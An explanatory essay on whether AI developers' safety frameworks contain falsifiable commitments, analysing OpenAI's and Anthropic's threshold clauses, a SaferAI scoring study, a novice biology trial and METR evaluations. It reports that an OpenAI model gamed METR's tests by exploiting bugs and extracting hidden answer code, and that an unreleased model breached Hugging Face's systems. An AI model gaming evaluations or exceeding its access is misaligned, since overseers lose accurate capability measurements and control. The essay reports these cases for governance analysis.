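# Can an AI developer be shown to have broken a safety commitment that rests on its own judgment?

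## What developers promise and where their judgment enters

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish policies called frameworks that describe how they assess and limit severe risks from those models. Two of the best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July 2026, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), in version 2. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Most frameworks cover the same few ways AI could cause harm on that scale: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research.

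A typical framework centres on a conditional promise. The developer names a threshold, meaning a level of dangerous capability or risk, and promises to hold back any model that reaches it until stronger safeguards are ready. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry when it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI then requires tighter security around the model, and safeguards against misuse before external release. A model reaches Critical when, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for that level. Conditional promises are appealing because a developer does not need heavy safeguards while its models are harmless, and outsiders know beforehand what should happen once the models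 become dangerous.

The idea dates from 2023. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR itself, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, introduced it that year, and the first framework followed in September. This was Anthropic's, and its promise was about as plain as such promises get. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research institute for AI governance. (Anthropic replaced that pledge in February 2026.)

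This form of commitment spread at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more have joined since. Each signatory promised to publish a framework that sets risk thresholds, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them. By December 2025, METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

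The later dispute has its origins in the Seoul text. Under one of its notes, it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold. But the companies promised to go ahead only if they themselves assess that the residual risk (the risk left after safeguards) would stay below the threshold.

Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has required large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines its thresholds and assesses whether a model has reached them.

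### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI has two frameworks, so any claim that it broke a commitment must identify which one contains that commitment. The Preparedness Framework is voluntary. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, addresses legal requirements. OpenAI names it as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which accompanies the EU's AI Act. When it published the newer framework, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

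The two documents overlap heavily. In cybersecurity and biology, the top two tiers of the governance framework repeat the Preparedness Framework's definitions of High and Critical almost word for word. But the documents differ in ways that matter in a dispute. In the governance framework, OpenAI sets a much lower bar for severe harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. That framework also covers the manipulation of people, which OpenAI handles outside the Preparedness Framework, but it has no tier at which development must halt. Approval to continue development depends instead on whether the residual risk is acceptable. OpenAI's plainest promise to stop is therefore in the Preparedness Framework, which it did not write to comply with the law.

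Anthropic also addresses its legal duties in compliance frameworks separate from its voluntary policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of grievances from Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, who calls the compliance framework weaker than the voluntary policy and says it contains no binding commitments on the use of models inside the company.

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. One of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had concluded that another, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. The new version does not appear to be public yet, and the old levels remain in use. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model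 in *Path to Astra*. On 5 November, it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

### Four decisions inside the promise

Between a threshold and the safeguards that should follow from it, the developer makes up to four decisions of its own.

At both companies, someone who works for the company decides whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic will consider its threshold for automated AI research met "if we determine that" either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress has accelerated dramatically for reasons that likely relate to automation. Dramatic acceleration means a doubling of the rate of progress, but applying that number also takes judgment, because Anthropic has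 to "observe or expect" the doubling and find it plausible that automation is a substantial cause. A commitment whose condition is what the developer concludes is a judgment clause.

OpenAI instead requires safeguards before it deploys a system that reaches High capability, which on its face makes the condition a fact about the model. Judgment enters when OpenAI decides whether a model has reached that level. It has set in advance the automated test scores that suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a body of company leaders, reviews the results and can decide that the model has crossed the threshold, decide that it hasn't, or ask for deeper research. Its decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so the scores inform the decision but don't determine it. Most other developers work in a similar way, though METR names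 xAI and Magic as the two that rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks.

This process ends in a determination, which the developer may report publicly in very few words. In April 2025, the system card for OpenAI's new models o3 and o4-mini included one sentence reporting that the Safety Advisory Group had determined that neither model reached High in any category. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model on its tests, risks and safeguards. Discretion can also work against the developer. OpenAI has treated models as past a threshold without direct evidence that they had reached it, because it could not rule out that they had.

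Once a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its Safety Advisory Group assesses them and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects, and a board committee oversees the decision. The company gives examples of suitable safeguards but cautions that they are not a "definitive checklist". An outsider could therefore confirm that a particular filter or monitor exists but would have no fixed standard for judging the safeguards as a whole insufficient.

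Deciding how much residual risk to accept is a different kind of judgment. Under the governance framework, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable risk levels", but it attaches no probability to that phrase. It does promise to document why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. Anthropic also considers benefits. In its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, it assesses the overall risk from its models and explains whether it believes that the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits". Two honest people could agree on everything about the safeguards and still disagree about whether the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the final decision. If the case for going ahead rests largely on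 the argument that rivals' models pose the danger anyway, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report.

The last decision is whether an exception applies, and both companies' exceptions depend on what competitors do. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first "rigorously confirm" this and assess that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also publicly acknowledge the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Anyone can check whether OpenAI has made the acknowledgement, but OpenAI itself assesses the overall risk.

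Anthropic's promise to delay itself depends on what the company believes about its competitors. If Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise holds only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

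Developers have a reason for leaving these decisions to their own judgment. Anthropic says the field is moving too fast for it to give "highly specific advance detail" on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or on which safeguards will then be enough. Microsoft, in the framework that METR excerpts, similarly defends qualitative thresholds because they allow flexibility while risk assessment is still developing. The argument is reasonable, since a developer that commits to a test in advance may be stuck with the wrong one. But Anthropic concedes that when developers rely on their own judgment, one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. It thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's safety case is adequate.

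### When a commitment is falsifiable

A developer breaches a commitment when the commitment's condition is met and the developer doesn't take the promised action. A commitment is falsifiable if some possible observation would show a breach. The term comes from the philosophy of science, where Karl Popper asked what observation would count against a theory. The observation only has to be possible, so it could come from an internal memo that no outsider will ever read.

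Anthropic's promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months is easy to check, since a seventh month without a report would show a breach. A promise conditioned on "If we determine that" is harder to check. It is still falsifiable in a narrow case, where Anthropic signs a finding that a model has crossed the threshold and then does none of what it promised for that case. But a high test score alone would not show a breach while the company sincerely concludes that the threshold is still some way off.

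Other sentences in a framework don't commit the developer to anything. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that "we expect to further update" the Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical. It designated Astra as Critical two weeks after announcing that a rewrite was in progress, and apparently before the rewrite was finished. Critics may fairly fault the company's planning, but OpenAI did not breach a commitment, because it had only stated an expectation.

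### Four complaints and their different remedies

Critics of these promises often confuse the complaint about falsifiability, that a promise cannot be broken, with three other complaints: that a breach cannot be seen, that nobody punishes a breach, and that the developer can rewrite the promise.

If a promise cannot be broken, the fault lies in its wording. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary from April 2025, makes this criticism of OpenAI's sections on safeguards. It says they generally leave out how much assurance the safeguards must give, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". If that is right, full access to OpenAI's files would not help an inspector find a breach, because there would be none to find, and the only remedy would be to reword the commitment.

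Even when a commitment is well worded, a breach can go unseen because outsiders lack access to the evidence. OpenAI may redact or summarise what it discloses about its tests and safeguards. Anthropic may redact its public Risk Reports, though at least 200 employees receive the full text. It must obtain an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report has significant redactions and covers a model that Anthropic itself has concluded crossed the automated-research threshold. Unless the Trust asks for one, then, an outside review becomes mandatory only after Anthropic has made the determination that an outsider might want to question. Inspection or a whistleblower could still reveal a hidden breach.

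The complaint about punishment concerns what happens after a violation. Both companies let staff report suspected violations and promise "appropriate and proportional" corrective action if a report proves true. In a serious case, Anthropic will notify its board and "may" notify the public. A voluntary policy offers little more than this. SB 53 matters because it legally requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law. But the threat of a fine would not deter a developer whose promise is worded so that nothing would count as breaking it.

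A developer that amends a commitment before its condition is met has not broken it, however much people relied on the old text. Anthropic calls its policy a "living document" and logs each change. The policy has gone through nine versions since September 2023, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August lists new wording for two thresholds among the recent changes. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its governance framework, with reasons, within 30 days. Anyone judging a particular case needs the version in force on the day of the decision, and should check the changelog for anything the developer removed shortly before.

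## How to test whether a commitment can be broken

Once a reader has the right version of a framework, the next step is to ask what would break each commitment in it. The answer depends mostly on the commitment's condition. Let R be "the model has reached the threshold", J be "the developer judges that the model has reached the threshold", and S be "the promised safeguards are in place".

### Three forms of commitment

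The simplest commitment has the form "if R, then S". A developer breaks it when R holds and S does not. The developer's opinion of the model is irrelevant, so a company that tested carefully, honestly but mistakenly concluded that R did not hold, and released the model without the safeguards required by S would still have broken the commitment.

A judgment clause has the form "if J, then S", where J means that the developer judges its model to have reached the threshold, and S means that it does what it promised. The developer breaches the clause only when J is true and S is false. Similarly, a landlord who promises to repair the boiler if he considers it broken, rather than if it breaks, can leave a broken boiler unrepaired without breaking his promise, as long as he doesn't consider it broken. The critics are therefore right, as a point of logic, that a developer that never judges its model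 to have reached the threshold cannot breach the clause, whatever the model can do. This holds even if the developer runs no tests and forms no view, because J is then false and the clause requires nothing.

The third form leaves the decision with the developer but adds a duty to judge reasonably on the evidence. J without S would breach it, as before, and so would a conclusion that no reasonable assessor could have reached on the evidence. The evidence has to include results that the developer could easily have obtained, because otherwise a developer could protect itself by not testing. A reasonable conclusion that later proves wrong is not a breach.

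The three forms give different answers in the cases below. In every case the safeguards are missing.

| What the model can do | What the developer judges | "If R, then S" | "If J, then S" | Duty to judge reasonably |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past the threshold | Past the threshold | Breach | Breach | Breach |
| Past the threshold | Not past it, on reasonable grounds | Breach | No breach | No breach |
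| Past the threshold | Not past it, against the evidence | Breach | No breach | Breach |
| Not past the threshold | Past the threshold | No breach | Breach | Breach |
| Not past the threshold | Not past it, against the evidence | No breach | No breach | Breach |

Developers worry about being punished for an honest mistake about whether R is true, and critics worry about mistakes that suit the developer. Either mistake breaches "if R, then S", but neither breaches "if J, then S", where J is the developer's own judgment that R is true. Only a duty to judge reasonably would make the convenient mistake a breach without also punishing the honest one.

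That duty also has a practical advantage, because a reviewer can prove that a judgment was unreasonable using only the evidence that the developer had or should have had. Proving a breach of "if R, then S" requires establishing what the model can really do, which current tests often cannot settle. In the last row, the model turns out to be harmless, but the developer has still broken its promise because it had no good grounds for its conclusion. The drawback of this form is that it leads to disputes over what counts as reasonable.

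### The strong thesis and the weak thesis

Critics of judgment clauses may mean that a developer cannot breach them (the strong thesis), or that it can but outsiders cannot establish that it has (the weak thesis).

Making a commitment depend on the developer's own judgment does not make it impossible to show a breach. A developer can judge that the condition for a safeguard has been met and still not have the safeguard in place, and whether it has made that judgment is an ordinary fact about the company. Once OpenAI had designated Astra as Critical, for example, it could no longer defend a missing safeguard by saying that the threshold had not yet been reached.

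How a critic could prove what a developer judged depends on the verb in the commitment. Anthropic's clause on automated research applies "if we determine that" the threshold is met, which suggests a formal decision. If Anthropic's executives privately thought that a model had crossed the threshold but never signed a finding, the company could argue that it had determined nothing. Its promise to delay lasts until "we no longer believe" that it has a significant lead, so there the company's actual belief counts. If Anthropic went ahead while its leaders were still telling each other that they had a significant lead, their emails could show a breach even without a signed finding.

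The strong thesis is correct only in its claim that no fact about the model can, by itself, show a breach of a pure judgment clause. This is a serious gap, because a released model is the one piece of evidence that outsiders can examine directly. A researcher who gets a released model to guide a novice through making a pathogen has shown that the developer was wrong about the model, but not that the developer broke its commitment.

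The weak thesis is closer to the truth, because the developer controls the minutes, drafts and messages that contain the evidence of what it concluded. A whistleblower or a court could still reveal those records.

Some sentences in frameworks do fit the strong thesis, for reasons that have little to do with judging thresholds. Sometimes the developer has written a permission where a reader expects a promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of xAI's framework. In February 2025, xAI committed to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August, the text read "we may notify". xAI cannot breach the August wording, because it complies whether or not it notifies law enforcement.

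In other cases the promised action is so open that almost anything would satisfy it. Google DeepMind wrote in its first framework, from May 2024, that it would "formulate a response plan" when a model reached certain early-warning results. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, objected that DeepMind had not tied particular safeguards to particular results, which left the text too imprecise for the company to commit to. He also pointed out that the framework never used the word "commit", though it used "aim" a lot. In the notation above, S was almost empty, so even a clear R would not have helped. A senior DeepMind employee replied in the comments that the company preferred to try the framework out first because the science was at an early stage, and that it was already testing for dangerous capabilities without a formal commitment. That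 is a reasonable defence of waiting, but it also confirms that DeepMind had not yet promised much.

### What a developer can still break

A developer usually accompanies a judgment clause with promises about tests, procedures and publications, and with factual claims that may be false. All of these can be checked even if the developer has complete freedom over the final decision.

Promises to run tests are the simplest to check. Microsoft commits to re-evaluate its models at least every six months, and the South Korean company Naver commits to do so every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold, according to Stelling and colleagues. A developer that misses the deadline has broken its commitment, whatever the tests would have shown.

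Procedural promises are just as definite, but it is harder for outsiders to check whether they are kept. In its governance framework, OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once every 12 months, and to present material updates to a committee of its foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary. It also promises to decide every six months whether to update its report on each of its most capable models. OpenAI can decide against an update, for instance because it plans to release a more capable model within a month. It would break the promise by failing to make a decision, and only someone inside the company would know that.

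Outsiders don't need special access, or knowledge of what a developer thought, to check whether it kept a promise to publish. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card (a report much like a system card), although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. One possible defence is that this promise was still in a draft when xAI released Grok 4, the month before it published the final framework in August 2025.

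A reviewer can also test a developer's statements of fact, such as a claim that outside experts reviewed its results. OpenAI's records might show that even its single sentence about o3 and o4-mini was false, because the Safety Advisory Group had never discussed the models or had decided otherwise. A false statement like this may not breach the promise about safeguards, but it gives a reviewer something definite to prove.

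A developer could run every test, hold every meeting and publish every document, and still reach a conclusion that its own evidence does not support. Independent audits may not catch this error. In the version of its policy that Stelling and colleagues examined, Anthropic committed to roughly annual outside reviews but limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". An auditor working within that limit could report that Anthropic had skipped a step, but not that it had reached the wrong conclusion.

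### OpenAI's section 2.3, line by line

In Section 2.3 of its governance framework, OpenAI describes how it decides whether a model has reached a threshold and whether to accept the remaining risk. This document is OpenAI's framework under California's SB 53, so a breach could lead to a fine. Stelling and colleagues put the fine at up to $1 million per violation, but note that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

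The section has nine sentences. Most are in the present tense ("we employ", "we review"), but OpenAI uses them to explain how it meets its legal obligations, so it is fair to read them as commitments.

| What OpenAI writes, in substance | What would breach it |
|---|---|
| It uses "science-backed evaluations" to inform its decision on acceptable risk. | Deciding without any evaluations |
| It treats a one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound. | Treating one result as the most that the model can do |
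| It takes account of the scale and probability of harm, and of whether the safeguards are sufficient. | Leaving one of these out |
| It reviews the risk tiers for each category and includes "appropriate safety margins". | Skipping a category, or allowing no margin |
| It has treated models as past a threshold when it could not rule this out. | Nothing, though the statement could be false |
| It runs a suite of evaluations before deployment, with performance levels set in advance. | Deploying first, or choosing the levels after seeing the scores |
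| Some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. | Nothing, because this is a caveat |
| It considers additional evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour. | Relying on the first suite of evaluations alone |
| Its determination reflects a "holistic judgment" on all the available evidence. | Ignoring evidence that it has |

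OpenAI could breach seven of the nine, so the strong thesis is false of the section as a whole. But reaching a wrong conclusion would not breach any of them. In the last sentence, OpenAI promises to consider all the available evidence without ruling out any conclusion. It could do so, decide that a model was below a threshold when most experts thought otherwise, and still comply with all nine.

The promise to test before deployment is the firmest, because it sets an order of events, and dated files could show whether OpenAI followed it. But outsiders don't have those files, and OpenAI does not publish the performance levels in the framework. Even a score above one of those levels would show only that a model "may" have reached a threshold. The framework also covers models that OpenAI has deployed externally, but covers internal deployment only in some cases, for the risk that a model evades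 oversight, so a powerful model that OpenAI keeps for its own researchers could fall outside it.

OpenAI's promise to treat a test result as a lower bound on a model's ability constrains its reasoning more. A model often performs better with better prompts or tools, so one round of testing may understate what an attacker could get from it. OpenAI would break the promise if its internal report cleared a model by reasoning that it couldn't do a task because it had failed a test once. But OpenAI doesn't say how much allowance to make for better performance, so even a very small one would comply.

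OpenAI promises to review the tiers for each category of risk, but its framework gives no tiers for one of the four categories, harmful manipulation. OpenAI also says that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three. This might already be a breach if the promise is read literally, but a fairer reading would take into account that OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory in the same document, and that it may have tiers it has not published.

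OpenAI wrote that it *has* treated models as past the threshold when it could not rule out that they were. This describes past practice, though critics could easily mistake it for a rule. If OpenAI had written that it *will* treat such models this way, the commitment would be much stronger, because it is far easier to show that OpenAI could not rule out that a model was past the threshold than to show that the model was past it. As written, if OpenAI were less cautious with its next model, critics could accuse it of inconsistency but not of a breach.

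Other conditions in the framework take different forms. OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels reads like "if R, then S", because it doesn't mention what OpenAI concludes. But OpenAI sets no standard of acceptable risk apart from its own determination under section 2.3, so in practice the promise works like a judgment clause. By contrast, for models subject to the EU's AI Act, OpenAI says it will update its report on a model if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. This condition depends on whether the grounds exist, so a reviewer could find that OpenAI had them after a serious incident, even if OpenAI had concluded that nothing had changed. OpenAI softens the duty by adding that it will update the report "as appropriate", but the clause shows that it can write a condition of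 the third form.

### Whether two observers would agree

Whether a commitment can be broken often depends on words like "appropriate" and "acceptable", so a reader needs a way to tell when such a word is too loose. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a guide to company safety policies published just before the first AI Safety Summit, contains a useful criterion. It recommends that developers tie each threshold to testable observations, so that any two people with "access to the same information" would agree on whether a model has met it. The guide was never binding, and the government offered it only as a point of reference.

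The observers have the same information, so this tests the commitment's wording, not whether outsiders can get the evidence. Two experts with OpenAI's complete file on a model might agree that it has crossed a threshold. If nobody outside the company can see that file, the problem is access, and the weak thesis applies. But if the experts agree on what the model did in every test and still disagree about whether it crossed the threshold, the problem is the wording.

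OpenAI's middle tier for biology and chemistry, which matches its High level, partly passes the test. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021, which would prevent many arguments. But the help must also be "meaningful", and two experts could agree that a model had raised novices' success rate from 10% to 15% but disagree about whether that increase was meaningful. OpenAI describes its cybersecurity tiers as "measurable thresholds" but gives no numbers for them and relies on phrases such as "reasonably hardened targets".

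Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, reports the criticism that observers could reasonably differ over what "meaningfully improved assistance" meant in OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework. He proposes that developers use a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can have a dangerous capability. These would be easier for observers to test for and agree on. But a model can have several of the smaller skills without the dangerous capability, so a developer might have to apply heavy safeguards to a model that does not need them.

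Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, warn that two people can read an imprecise commitment and disagree about what the developer promised. They suggest a stricter test, based on scientific replication, in which a framework should be detailed enough for a third party to carry it out independently. No third party could carry out section 2.3 from the published text, because it omits the performance levels, the safety margins and how OpenAI weighs conflicting evidence.

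It would be unfair to judge developers by the UK criterion without the qualification that directly follows it. The UK government concedes that the science of AI evaluation is young, and that no set of testable observations is likely to detect every identified risk reliably enough. It therefore suggests that developers also consider wider evidence, such as expert forecasts and worrying results that turn up unexpectedly. This is close to what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment.

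A commitment can combine testable observations with the developer's judgment if the observations set a minimum. A developer could promise to apply safeguards whenever a model produces certain results, and use its judgment only to add further cases. Under section 2.3, however, OpenAI can judge that a model has reached a threshold despite low scores, or that it has not despite high ones.

### The SaferAI study

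Stelling and colleagues scored 12 frameworks from across the industry in a study for SaferAI, an organisation that rates how AI companies manage risk. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. A developer scored 0% on a criterion if its framework didn't mention the matter, and 100% if the framework met the highest standard. The researchers gave a firm "we will" more credit than "we may consider", so their scores partly measure the extent to which a developer has made promises it could break.

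The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The researchers deliberately chose a benchmark beyond current practice, and they accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A developer that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%, which is a more useful comparison because it reflects what companies have already achieved.

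The worst result for anyone trying to prove a breach concerns risk tolerance, the maximum risk a developer is willing to accept. Meta scored highest, at 22%, and OpenAI scored 16%. OpenAI got a little credit for defining severe harm in deaths and dollars, but it doesn't say what probability of that harm it would accept. No other developer specifies both severity and probability either. So when a company declares a risk acceptable, critics have no published limit to compare it with.

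The researchers also found that most developers keep discretion over important steps. They use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" about pausing development, and they usually leave the final decision to their executives. Many promise to develop safeguards later without naming them. Stelling and colleagues allow that this "may be pragmatic given technical uncertainty", but argue that it limits what outsiders can assess before a risk materialises. They conclude that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn how to manage risk than to holding them to account. This is a version of the weak thesis, because they claim only that vague commitments make it difficult to determine whether a developer has kept its word, not that they make it impossible.

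The study has limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. They scored the frameworks rather than the companies' conduct, so a careful company with a short framework could score lower than a careless one with a long framework. They also checked whether a commitment was present without judging its quality, so a developer could earn credit for a clear threshold that was far too high. Anthropic's score is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced. The researchers also disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%.

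The scoring is itself subjective. The researchers admit that reasonable evaluators might disagree about where "partially addressed" ends and "moderately addressed" begins, so their own scale would have trouble meeting the UK criterion. To address this, they had several people review every score and published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780, so a reader who disagrees with a score can at least see where the disagreement lies.

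Technical uncertainty justifies some kinds of discretion better than others. A developer that matched the best of the 12 on every aspect of governance, which includes who makes decisions, who audits them and what the company reports, would score 75%, while the median is 20%. A developer that did the same on risk analysis, which includes setting tolerances and thresholds, would score only 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods for analysing risk may not exist yet, whereas good governance practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. If that is right, OpenAI has a decent reason not to fix in advance the score that would prove a model can help to make a weapon. xAI can't give the same reason for writing that it "may" notify law enforcement, because deciding whether to notify them doesn't depend on advances in testing.

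## What current tests can and cannot settle

Developers defend their discretion by arguing that the tests are too immature to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic made this argument in February 2026, when it announced the version of its policy that dropped the pause pledge. The company had hoped that crossing a threshold would be clear enough to persuade other developers and governments to act as well, but it found its thresholds "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models had clearly come close to a threshold, and the company still could not tell whether they had crossed it.

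Anthropic gives biology as an example. Its models now pass most of the tests that it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer make a strong argument that the risk is low. But a model that answers hard questions about viruses may be of little use to a novice in a laboratory, so passing these tests is not a strong argument that the risk is high either. Anthropic calls this the "zone of ambiguity". It looked for better evidence and supported a long laboratory trial, but says the results remain ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

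Quick tests can give conflicting results for the same model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports an example for a coding model released in February. The model beat the median expert's score of 22% on virology troubleshooting questions but fell short of the median expert's 42% on open-ended questions about laboratory protocols. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology despite the mixed results.

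This is a serious argument against committing to a decisive test years in advance. If Anthropic had promised in 2023 to treat any model that passed the quick biology tests as having crossed the threshold, it would now be bound by results it thinks prove little. If it had promised to go by a laboratory trial, it would have to hold each model back for months or release it before knowing the result.

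### A trial with novices in a laboratory

The most direct way to find out whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology is to have them attempt a related but safer task in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. It may or may not be the trial that Anthropic supported, but it shows why such trials can produce ambiguous results.

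The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. They received objectives but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used AI.

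The trial mainly measured whether participants completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). This is weak evidence that AI doesn't help, because far fewer people succeeded than the researchers had expected. They had planned the trial on the assumption that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. With only nine successes in total, they calculate that they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

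Other results suggest that AI may help novices. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing that chance by about a quarter or more than doubling it.

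If a developer had set its threshold at a tenfold increase in novices' success, the trial would be good evidence that these models, used by these participants, did not reach it. But OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful" help, and even a larger trial that found exactly a 1.4-fold increase would not show whether that was enough. Hong and colleagues note that the field has no consensus on this.

The result also dates from the summer of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the middle of the trial, and the researchers published their findings six months after it ended. Participants' use of the models varied enormously, and 40% of those with AI access never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. The researchers therefore warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case, which safety thresholds are meant to address.

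### One model with three time horizons

Testers can score a model against thresholds for automated AI research without novices or a laboratory, but they may not know what the score means. METR times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and tests the model on the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. The model's "50% time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, at which the curve crosses 50%.

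In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The result depended on how METR treated such attempts.

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
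|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the range METR trusts |

None of these treatments is obviously right. A model that breaks into the grading system has shown skill, though not the skill the task was meant to measure, and it might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. But counting cheating as success would credit the model with work it never did. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement.

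METR still concluded that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It inferred this from other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and from the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This supports the developers' position better than anything they have written themselves, because an outside evaluator found that its best-known measure had failed and then made a judgment on all the evidence, as OpenAI says its own Safety Advisory Group does.

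METR's support has limits, though. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that rested on confidential information, and METR tells readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. METR's conclusion also covered only the Critical threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported that Sol did not reach High either, a lower threshold set at roughly the ability of a good mid-career research engineer. METR had not said that Sol was below High.

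A very uncertain measurement can still support a conclusion if the whole interval falls on one side of the threshold. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, at between 75 and 350 minutes, and still judged the model a low-risk, incremental improvement.

### How many tasks would be enough

A hypothetical example shows how this happens. Suppose that a model reaches a threshold if it can solve 60% of tasks of a certain kind. The developer picks 50 such tasks at random, and the model solves 27 of them, or 54%. That looks like a pass for the developer, but another 50 tasks would probably have given a different score. The usual formula for the 95% margin of error is

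1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the score and n is the number of tasks. Here it gives about 14 percentage points, so the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 68%. The test cannot place the model on either side of the line.

With about 265 tasks and the same score, the margin would shrink to six points, just enough to separate 54% from 60%. The number of tasks needed rises steeply as a model's score gets closer to the threshold. The developer would need more than 2,300 tasks to separate 58% from 60%.

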